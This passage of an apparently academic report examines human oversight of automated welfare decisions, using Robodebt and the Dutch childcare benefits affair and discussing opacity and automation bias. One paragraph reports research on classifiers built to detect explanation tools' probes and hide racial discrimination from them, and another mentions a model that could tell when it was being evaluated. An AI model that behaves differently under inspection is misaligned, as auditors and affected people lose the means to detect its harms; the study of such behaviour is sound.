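A human presence can also protect a system's reputation before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the careless use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. The paper traces the phrase to control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller instructs a machine, and the sensors report the results back. A person can be part of that loop. A decision on a benefit claim usually has no such feedback, so the phrase can suggest continuous control that doesn't exist.

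Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they think the claim of human control is probably humanwashing. They also cite Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies avoid accountability.

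Their test may be unfair to a new system, since missing evidence could just mean that nobody has had time to collect any. But an agency that cites its officers as a reason for a low risk rating is asserting that they reduce the risk, and unlike claimants, it holds the files needed to check this.

### Can control be meaningful without better outcomes?

What makes human control meaningful depends on which account is used. An agency could satisfy Article 36's requirements, or show that a responsible and well-informed manager was behind its suspensions, without showing that any claimant was better off. Meeting either standard may still be useful, because a claimant who wants an explanation or an apology needs someone who can give one, even if the original decision was correct.

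The EDPS's definitions are at the other extreme because they include improvement in the meaning of both words. Taken literally, they imply that an officer who carefully checked a model that never made mistakes would not provide meaningful oversight, since she would have nothing to improve.

Sterz and colleagues' account falls in between. Their conditions describe what the officer is able and willing to do, so she could meet them in a month when no errors came up. But she needs *enough* knowledge and power to reduce the risk, and an agency probably can't know that she has enough without checking how she performs. Tracking raises a similar problem, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's response to reasons to be demonstrable and verifiable.

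Counting overrides is not an adequate check. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 suspensions, of which 100 are wrongful, and two officers reviewing the same proposals each reject 50, an override rate of 5 per cent. An officer who rejects at random will save about 5 claimants from a wrongful suspension and cancel about 45 justified ones. A careful officer might save 40 claimants and cancel only 10 justified suspensions.

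A better method is to plant errors. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at security checks and records whether the screener spots them. The agency could do the same with files that contain known mistakes. This tests the tracking conditional directly by checking whether payment would continue if there were no good reason to stop it, and it works even when real mistakes are rare. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the ones the model actually makes. The officers would also need to work under their usual time limits and penalties, because otherwise the agency would be testing better oversight than its claimants receive.

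## Why less human control may raise the risk to rights

The agency can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its officers catch, but it also needs a reason to involve officers at all. Lawyers and philosophers give five main reasons, which concern scale, individual circumstances, dignity, answerability and remedy. These reasons support different safeguards, only some of which assign a person to every file.

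### The same mistake, many times over

The argument from scale has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model applies the same rules to every claim.
2. A flaw in the rules therefore produces the same mistake in every claim with the relevant feature.
3. Because similar claims all get the same result, no inconsistency alerts the agency.
4. So a flawed model will harm more people than a flawed officer before anyone corrects it.

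If a welfare model treats gifts from relatives as undeclared wages, it will make that mistake for every claimant who receives such gifts, while an officer with the same misunderstanding would get only her own files wrong. Speed makes this worse, since welfare decisions now happen at "warp speed and massive scale", according to the *Carney Public Lecture 2025* (2026).

However, a mistake that an automated system repeats is easier to repair. An engineer who finds the flaw can correct it once and search the records for everyone it affected, while a manager with 200 officers has no similar way to find out what each of them has misunderstood. But the engineer has to find the flaw first, and in the payment records a wrongful suspension looks just like a justified one. The argument therefore supports having some reliable way to detect errors. Having an officer review every file is one option, but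 thoroughly checking a random sample might work better.

### Facts outside the model

Many legal rules depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. A model responds only to the information it receives, whereas an officer can notice something odd, phone the claimant and take the answer into account. An agency that removes the officer may therefore lose its only way to learn about an unforeseen circumstance. Suppose a claimant's savings rise above the limit because she is holding money for her brother's funeral. Under design B an officer might phone her to ask about the increase, but under design A she loses her payments.

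Software is less limited in this respect than it used to be. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool read the hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool would recommend a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. A tool like this could consider the funeral if the claimant had mentioned it, but not something that nobody had said or written down. The plan was also meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee little time to ask about anything missing.

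Discretion also carries risks, because an officer who can excuse one claimant can treat another harshly, and confident, articulate people probably get more out of a phone call. Written guidance and appeals can limit such favouritism, but they cannot make a model's output reflect a fact missing from its data. That limitation matters little when the only issue is whether a form arrived by Friday, but a great deal when the legal test is whether a suspension would cause hardship.

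### Being judged only by a machine

The argument from dignity would apply even to a model that never made a mistake:

1. Respecting a person includes treating her as someone with reasons of her own, and not only as an instance of a pattern.
2. Only another person can give her that recognition.
3. A serious decision that no person has considered therefore fails to respect her, even if it is correct.

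Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions. Palmiotto traces this restriction partly to the fear that full automation could damage human dignity. The article is also meant to protect people's ability to take part in decisions about themselves.

Critics can reply that human officials can also humiliate people. A claimant who has to describe domestic violence to a bored or contemptuous officer might well prefer a web form. Defenders of the argument need only claim that a machine can't show respect, not that every officer does. But this defence implies that respect requires someone to actually consider the case. An officer who approves a suspension in 30 seconds gives the claimant almost no recognition, so her approval does little for the claimant's dignity.

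The argument also seems stronger for accusations than for routine approvals, because few people would feel degraded if a computer renewed their housing support without human involvement.

### Nobody to answer for the decision

Whoever is answerable for a decision must justify it and accept the consequences if it was wrong, and a machine can do neither. When a model suspends a claim, its developer can blame the agency's data, the agency can blame the developer's model, and the minister can blame both. Each may be partly right, but the claimant gets no answer. Palmiotto mentions a related fear behind Article 22, that human decision-makers will abdicate their responsibility.

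The obvious objection is that the agency remains legally responsible for its suspensions, whether an officer or a neural network decides them. Adding a person may make matters worse if that person becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* also warns against relying on a human reviewer to make a system accountable.

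Legal responsibility does not guarantee that anyone inside the agency understands the model or has a reason to prevent its mistakes. The agency could address this by putting a named senior official in charge of the model, with the power to shut it down and a duty to explain its results. That official wouldn't need to read every file. Accountability is therefore a good reason to put someone in charge of either design, but a weak reason to prefer design B to design A.

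### Nobody to persuade

The EU Charter guarantees an effective remedy to people whose rights have been violated. To obtain one, a claimant has to learn the grounds for the suspension, make her case, and reach someone who can change the result and might be persuaded to do so. If the agency leaves the decision to the model and replies only with automatic messages, she can't reach such a person.

She may still be able to appeal to a tribunal, where a person will listen to her. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition of fair procedure. Such a right could be satisfied even if a machine made the first decision.

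Appeals take time, and a claimant's rent may be due before one is decided. Many people never appeal. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, draws on research into "administrative burden", the effort of learning about and complying with a state programme and the stress of dealing with it. These burdens tend to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources. A later appeal may be enough for a disputed library fine, but a household that depends on a payment needs the chance to persuade a person before the money stops.

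### Human deciders make mistakes too

Machines should be compared with real officers, who get tired, misread documents and have prejudices. Two of them can reach opposite decisions on identical claims. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines whether people should have a right to a human decider. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq finds each justification for that right inadequate and suggests a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is similarly critical of Article 22, concluding that the right has failed on all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency.

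On this view, an assessor should compare the measured errors of each arrangement. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation. Consistency is partly a rights issue because equal treatment requires an agency to treat like cases alike. A fixed model gives identical claims the same score whenever it assesses them. An auditor can also change the nationality on a thousand test files and check whether the scores change. The same test would be much harder to run on a human officer, who would probably notice the repeated files.

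A model can be consistent and still unfair. If the agency trained it on the files of officers who distrusted foreigners, it might reproduce their bias across the whole country. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) also reject the inference that, because human judgement is deeply flawed, machines must be better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

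Their criticism rules out a general presumption that machines do better than officers, but it doesn't justify the opposite presumption. Where the possible harm is a countable error, such as stopping a lawful claimant's payment, the advocates of measurement are right. An agency shouldn't claim that either its officers or its model makes claimants safer until it has compared the two.

### Counting the errors that remain

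Suppose the agency has 100,000 lawful claimants and its model would wrongly suspend 5 per cent of them. Under design A, 5,000 people lose payments they are entitled to. Under design B, officers who catch 60 per cent of these mistakes prevent 3,000 wrongful suspensions and leave 2,000. Officers with the same job title and the same power to override the model may catch only 2 per cent, preventing 100 wrongful suspensions and leaving 4,900.

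Officers can also overturn correct results. Suppose the model correctly flags another 3,000 people for suspension because they have no entitlement, and the officers decline to suspend a tenth of them. The agency then keeps paying 300 people by mistake. The total is now 2,300 errors with the first group of officers and 5,200 with the second, and the second total is higher than if the model had decided alone.

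In general, the number of errors after review is:

$$R = M(1-c) + Kv$$

Human review reduces the total number of wrong results only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, that is, if Mc is greater than Kv. Here M is the number of wrong results from the machine, c is the share of them that reviewers correct, K is the number of correct results that reviewers see, and v is the share of those that they wrongly overturn.

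Under the formula, a human check can increase the total number of errors once the model improves. If the agency improves its model until it wrongly suspends only 200 people, the more careful officers will reverse 120 of those suspensions. But they will still reject 300 justified ones, so total errors will rise from 200 to 380.

But these errors are not equally serious. The 120 people would have lost income they were entitled to, while the 300 mistakes cost public money. If one wrongful suspension is more than two and a half times as bad as one wrongful payment, the officers are still worth having. That condition seems easy to meet for an assessor concerned with fundamental rights.

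The comparison should also include officers working without a model. If they would wrongly suspend 7 per cent of lawful claimants, or 7,000 people, the model would lead to fewer wrongful suspensions even with nearly useless reviewers.

Even with accurate figures, the formula counts 2,000 wrongful suspensions the same way whether they are spread evenly or fall mainly on one nationality, and whether they last a day or a year. It leaves out dignity and answerability, so it doesn't count a claimant who is rightly suspended but can't find anyone to explain why. It also treats the number of cases as fixed, although an agency that can check claims cheaply may decide to check many more.

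### Robodebt and the fortnightly average

Australia's Robodebt scheme tests these arguments on a real benefits agency. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover money from welfare recipients who had supposedly under-reported their wages. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that it was not technically an AI system, and its central calculation was indeed a simple division. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process, which ran as follows:

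1. The software took a person's annual income from tax office records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the income that the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, the department demanded repayment.

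A student might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income for those 13 fortnights. The software would divide her 13,000 dollars by 26 and assign 500 dollars to every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden 6,500 dollars while on benefits. Australian law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight, so the method was unlawful. It was most likely to be wrong about people with irregular work, who are common among welfare recipients.

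Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only started an investigation. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the overview of a 2023 royal commission (a formal public inquiry) extracted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply payment details.

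Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The online system's trial release covered about 1,000 people, and in September 2016 the system was sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of the people it had processed, had debts based on averaging. Carney counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people over the life of the scheme. Jenkins (2021) reports in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* that the Federal Court's 2021 figure for people with unlawfully asserted debts was lower, at roughly 433,000.

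About 381,000 people had paid around 751 million Australian dollars towards these debts, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court identified a further group of about 13,000 who did owe something but had paid too much. The government agreed to a further settlement in 2025, which the court approved in June 2026. The scheme has now cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

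The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had made many people feel like criminals. The commission was also aware that some people with alleged debts had died by suicide, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### What automation added to an unlawful policy

People chose the averaging method and decided that recipients would have to disprove their debts. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention it. The department also ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. A conscientious officer who followed that rule would have sent the student the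 same false bill. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, describe Robodebt as a malign bureaucratic process, meant directly or collaterally to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients.

Automation greatly increased the scale of the unlawful policy. The department went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending that many letters every week, and its projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. In the formula, M rose with the number of cases while c fell. Self Employed Australia reported a whistle-blower's claim that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The software also made mistakes unrelated to averaging. It sometimes deleted declared income, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

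CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. This seems to explain how the harm became so large and why so little stopped it, but not why the debts were unlawful.

Robodebt only partly supports the argument from scale. The errors were repeated, but many people noticed them. The pilot results had already implied that about 60 per cent of interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. By the end of 2016, newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Better detection would have achieved little, because the people in charge had the evidence and continued the scheme anyway.

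The argument about individual circumstances is stronger, because the old reviews could show that someone had worked for only half the year. The new process usually showed this only if the recipient proved it.

Investigators could still trace decisions to individuals despite the software, but only a decade after the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent complaints investigator, in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials it found against for prosecution, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

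The argument from remedy has the strongest support. UTS (2023) notes that the letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not judge whether a debt was wrong and found it very difficult to challenge. Some recipients still took their cases to a tribunal and won, because the tribunal found that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. A person's power to correct individual debts therefore did little to help other recipients.

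Carney asks what would happen to a future scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The courts ended Robodebt's income averaging because it was unlawful, and they might have had no grounds to stop a lawful scheme with a blatant factual error. Carney doubts that anything short of a change of government would have stopped such a scheme under the checks that existed at the time.

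The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability. Neither of these two recommendations on automation requires a person to make each decision, although the lawyer quoted by IDM took the commission's basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". The scheme's manual version of 2015 suggests why requiring a human decision-maker would not have been enough.

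## Why systems that are hard to inspect may need stronger protection

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division, but its letters did not explain it, so most recipients had no way to check it. A simple system can therefore still be opaque. It matters who needs the reasons and what stops them from getting them, because a remedy for one obstacle may not remove another.

### Three kinds of opacity

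Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity:

- Secrecy: a company or public authority deliberately keeps the workings of a system to itself.
- Technical illiteracy: the workings are available, but the people who need them can't read code or statistics.
- Complexity: the system is a learned model whose workings are hard to follow even for specialists with full access.

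An agency can end secrecy by publishing its model and can pay for an expert to advise claimants who lack technical knowledge, but neither measure makes a complex model understandable.

A system may remain hard to understand even after it is disclosed. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports negotiated for months before obtaining the machine learning model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients. Its journalists then designed an experiment to show how the system cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. They warn that the agencies using such systems do not necessarily understand them.

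### Why the weights are not reasons

A simple scorecard might add 10 points to a claimant's fraud score for each house move. A claimant who sees the scorecard can object that she moved twice, not three times, or that moving house is not a sign of fraud.

In a neural network, the effect of a house move depends on everything else in the file. Suppose one node in the network combines a claimant's house moves in the past year, m, with the number of gaps in her wages, g:

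$$h = \max(0,\; m + g - 3)$$

The node then adds 20h points to the claimant's score. For a claimant with two moves and no wage gaps, a third move adds nothing, because h stays at zero. For a claimant with two moves and two gaps, a third move raises h from 1 to 2 and adds 20 points. Both results come from the same weights, so the weights alone don't show how many points a move will add.

With one node, anyone can work out how the network produces a score. A deep network can have millions of nodes that feed into one another, and a node in the middle may respond to several unrelated things. An engineer with every weight could reproduce a claimant's score exactly and still be unable to give her a reason she could dispute, such as "your landlord reports a lower rent than you do".

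### Explanations after the fact

Several methods are meant to explain a model's result without examining its internal workings. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a claim, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to those results. SHAP takes the difference between a claimant's score and the average score, and assigns a share of it to each feature of her claim. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "if you had moved house one fewer time, you would not have been flagged".

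These methods describe how the model behaves, and the description can be wrong or incomplete. If the agency adds a third move to the claim of the woman who has moved twice and has no wage gaps, it will find that moving house has no effect, even though it can change the model's result for other claimants. An explanation may also name a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for nationality.

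A developer can fool explanation methods on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that could tell real cases from the artificial copies these methods generate. The classifiers discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless feature on the copies, so the explanations mostly pointed to that feature. An agency that buys a model and relies on the seller's explanations has little protection against this.

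The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies should avoid the problem by using models that people can read in the first place. Her argument has two main premises:

1. If a simple explanation matched a complex model perfectly, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether hers is one of them.
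2. For data in tables with meaningful columns, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. This premise is plausible for income, rent and household size, which make up most of a benefits file. It is much weaker for photographs, recorded speech and long documents, where deep networks have a large advantage. An agency that wants to score ordinary claims with a deep network should at least have to show that a good scorecard performs worse.

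### What interpretability research can show

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems the field had yet to solve. Its contributors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

At least one leading team has since given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his Google DeepMind team turned to narrower work that it can test on current models. One of his examples is Anthropic's research on a model that could tell when it was being evaluated. Researchers got better results from steering, a simple technique that adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, than from more complex methods. The DeepMind team's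 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that the new approach has already proved more promising.

A developer can benefit from an interpretability tool that catches only some problems, but a claimant needs to know whether the explanation of her own suspension is correct. These tools might give her lawyer a lead to investigate, though an agency can't yet rely on them for its official reasons.

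### Passenger screening and the right to a remedy

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice treated opacity as a threat to the right to an effective remedy. The case concerned a directive under which authorities compare air passengers' booking data with "pre-determined" criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, quotes the two most relevant passages.

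The court held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, their weights or the assessment process without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective remedy, since someone who can't find out why she was singled out will struggle to persuade a judge that the match was a mistake.

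Opacity and change after release are different problems. A deep network is opaque even if it never changes, and a scorecard that adjusts its own points every night may be fully readable on any given day. The court's reasoning about remedies also applies to the unchanging network.

The court was interpreting one word in one directive, so its judgment does not ban public authorities from using machine learning in general. The court also allowed authorities to withhold the criteria from passengers during the administrative procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

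### A ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the logic behind it, the credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more.

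An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice, however, held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

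Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal to explain. If an organisation claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment deals well with secrecy and illiteracy, but it leaves organisations that use deep networks in a difficult position, because their explanations have to be both simple and true. "Equal weighting" was simple, but it apparently didn't describe the assessment that lost CK her contract. If Rudin is right, a simplified account of a deep network will always be false for some people. An agency that can't meet both requirements probably shouldn't use the model for decisions covered by this right. The right applies to decisions that the GDPR treats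 as solely automated, so an officer's involvement could put design B outside it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a missing signature or a late payment could lead the authorities to demand large sums, payable at once. Some families were evicted. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

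Many of the causes had nothing to do with AI, including harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings. But from April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office also used a risk model for childcare and rent benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked:

1. Staff supplied thousands of examples of correct and incorrect applications.
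2. The model found which indicators, such as a long distance between home and nursery, distinguished the two groups, and gave each a weight.
3. Every month it gave each application awaiting a decision a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2.
4. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. New applicants sometimes waited months for their money, while existing recipients kept their old payments but had to wait for any increase.

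The officials did not know why the model had selected an application or what score it had received. They checked the application against the legal requirements and could ask the applicant for documents. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities also consistently refused to explain their decisions to parents, even when parents asked which evidence was missing.

Amnesty calls the model a black box and warns that nobody may be able to understand a self-learning system's decisions. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests a simpler explanation for the opacity. It found that training produced a scorecard with points for each indicator. Investigators obtained eight scorecards, and on the one from May 2018, nationality had two possible values, 8 and −1. Someone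 at the benefits office could read the model, but the office didn't show the officials handling the files which indicators had raised a score. The model was opaque to them mostly because their own organisation withheld this information, and a more interpretable model wouldn't have changed that.

### When a what-if explanation misses discrimination

Non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice later suggested for CK might not have shown the parents that nationality affected their scores.

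The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a later letter to parliament, reported that people in the highest risk group usually scored high on many indicators. Changing only one of them would probably not have changed the selection. Suppose five characteristics, one of them non-Dutch nationality, each add 20 points, and the office checks anyone with 60 or more. A single mother with all five has 100 points. She would still have 80 if she were Dutch, so the office could truthfully tell her that her nationality made no difference to her selection. Another woman with non-Dutch nationality and two other characteristics has 60 points. She would have 40 if she were Dutch, and the office would not check her. The rule treats both women worse than Dutch applicants, but only the second would learn this from a what-if explanation.

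According to a December 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the pattern in the model's results became clear only when someone looked at many high-scoring applications together. In late 2019, when the model had been running for more than six years, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from a single month at the request of an advisory committee. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below 20,000 euros were over-represented.

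### Officials can't see into their own minds either

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often expect more transparency from machines than from human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect a caseworker's neurons, and her account of why she distrusted a claimant may be sincere but omit the real cause, such as the claimant's accent.

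Human reasoning is also opaque, which is a good objection to demanding a full account of a model's mechanisms. But the law requires officials to give reasons that connect the facts of a case to a legal rule, not a full account of their thinking, and a claimant can test those reasons without knowing what went on in the official's head. If the official writes that a parent failed to pay her share of the nursery fee, the parent can produce a receipt. An agency could give the same kind of reason after an opaque model had flagged the file.

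The Dutch affair partly supports the objection, because the parents' most urgent problem was that officials wouldn't explain their decisions. Even a perfect explanation of the risk score wouldn't have told a parent which document to send. But the legal reasons for stopping a parent's payment don't explain why the office checked her and not her neighbour. To find discrimination in that selection, someone has to examine the model or its results.

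### Would good test results be enough?

Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) compares opaque AI with medical treatments that doctors used successfully long before anyone knew how they worked. If careful trials show that a drug helps patients, a doctor may prescribe it without being able to explain the mechanism. On this view, an agency should prefer an opaque model with good test results to a readable one that makes more mistakes.

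The comparison works best when the test has a reliable correct answer. In the Netherlands, officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases that the model selected, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of how staff handled those cases. This rate does not reliably show that the model was accurate, because the officials applied very strict rules, and the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that a benefit could be wrongly cut when applicants didn't send documents or the office failed to record them properly.

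The study gives some idea of how often this could have happened. Officials requested information by letter in 448 of 600 sampled childcare cases selected by the model. In 221 of those cases they received no reply or an incomplete one, but they sent a reminder in only 71. Some of the 150 applicants who got no reminder may have had no right to the money, while others may have missed a letter. The office also used the results of these checks as new training examples, so an unanswered letter could teach the model that similar applications were incorrect. Adding randomly selected applications would have reduced this problem but not removed it, because officials judged those under strict rules too.

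Reliable testing is still essential, and it can reveal patterns across a group that individual explanations miss. But it doesn't replace explanations for the person affected. Even if a model is right about 98 per cent of the claims it flags, a claimant it wrongly flags needs to know what to dispute.

### Simple models can do as much damage

Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch scorecard was complex in Burrell's third sense. An assessor who worried only about deep networks would have missed both.

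The Dutch study also suggests that the model was not the reason for the harsh treatment. It found no sign that officials were stricter with the model's selections than with cases from other checks. Officials telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of 1,200 cases selected by the model, compared with 83 of 1,200 in the comparison groups. The evidence is weaker for rent benefits because the comparison group was unsuitable. The benefits office's own staff reviewed the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study did not consider whether the model should have selected these people. Selection exposed them to rules under which a small mistake could cost the entire benefit.

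The model's readability made the discrimination easier to prove, because the data protection authority could point to the nationality entry on a scorecard. With a deep network, investigators would have had to infer it from tests. But readability only helps if somebody examines the model. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which was meant to show how long they had been in the country. The ministry described this indicator in documents it sent to parliament in November 2021, but did not point out its link with nationality until the following April.

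The objection is therefore a reason not to assume that a simple model is safe. But complexity can still make harm worse, because a flaw that takes longer to find will usually affect more people.

### A reviewer without reasons

Opacity can also cancel the benefit of having an officer in the process. Suppose the benefits agency uses design B, and its model wrongly proposes 1,000 suspensions. In 400 cases, the model used a false record, such as someone else's bank account. In the other 600, the records were correct, but the model drew a bad conclusion from them, for example by treating repeated house moves as a sign of fraud.

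An officer who sees only a score can still compare the records with the claimant's documents. If she finds half of the false records, she prevents 200 wrongful suspensions. She can't correct the model's bad conclusions because she doesn't know what they are, and she may assume that the score reflects something she has missed. If she knew that house moves had raised the score, she could phone the claimant and learn about the violent partner. If she caught half of these cases too, she would prevent another 300 suspensions. Review would then correct 50 per cent of the errors instead of 20 per cent, with the same officer and the same level of automation.

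Under design A, nobody reviews the case before the payment stops, so opacity matters only when the claimant appeals. Opacity therefore increases the initial risk most in designs that depend on a reviewer. An assessor working through the Council of Europe's questions about opacity needs to consider who is supposed to catch the errors.

Dutch officials saw neither an application's score nor the reasons for it. There is a reasonable case for hiding the score, since officials who didn't know whether it was 0.81 or 0.99 could not be swayed by the difference. Experiments have also found that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong result. But without the reasons, officials couldn't see when nationality had raised a score, so they were in no position to object. The government told Amnesty International that the data protection authority had not found officials stopping benefits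 because of nationality. Amnesty replied that the unequal treatment had already happened when the model selected people for checks.

The benefits office later designed a replacement that uses fixed indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, instead of learned weights. The official knows why the system selected an application and tells the applicant. In September 2021 the office decided to try the replacement on 500 applications for rent benefit.

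## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

An officer who knows why a model flagged a claim can check the reason, but she may still accept it without checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and overlook evidence against it, leads to two kinds of mistake. The officer makes an error of commission if she suspends a claim because the model wrongly flagged it, and an error of omission if she misses an obvious fraud because the model didn't flag it.

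Some people have the opposite tendency, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they may do so even with clear evidence that the machine is more accurate than they are.

Selective reliance means following the machine's advice when it fits one's existing beliefs, including prejudices. An officer who does this can still catch a respectable share of the machine's errors. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 citizens and 100 foreigners, and an officer who distrusts foreigners rejects 60 of the wrong flags against citizens but only 20 of those against foreigners. She catches 80 of the 200 mistakes, but 80 foreigners lose their payments, compared with 40 citizens, although the model made the same number of mistakes about each group.

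### People working with generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. They report results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

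People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53. Some of the experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. An agency that only compared its officers' work before and after buying a model would probably see an improvement. To find out whether the officers improved on the model's results, it would also have to test the model without them.

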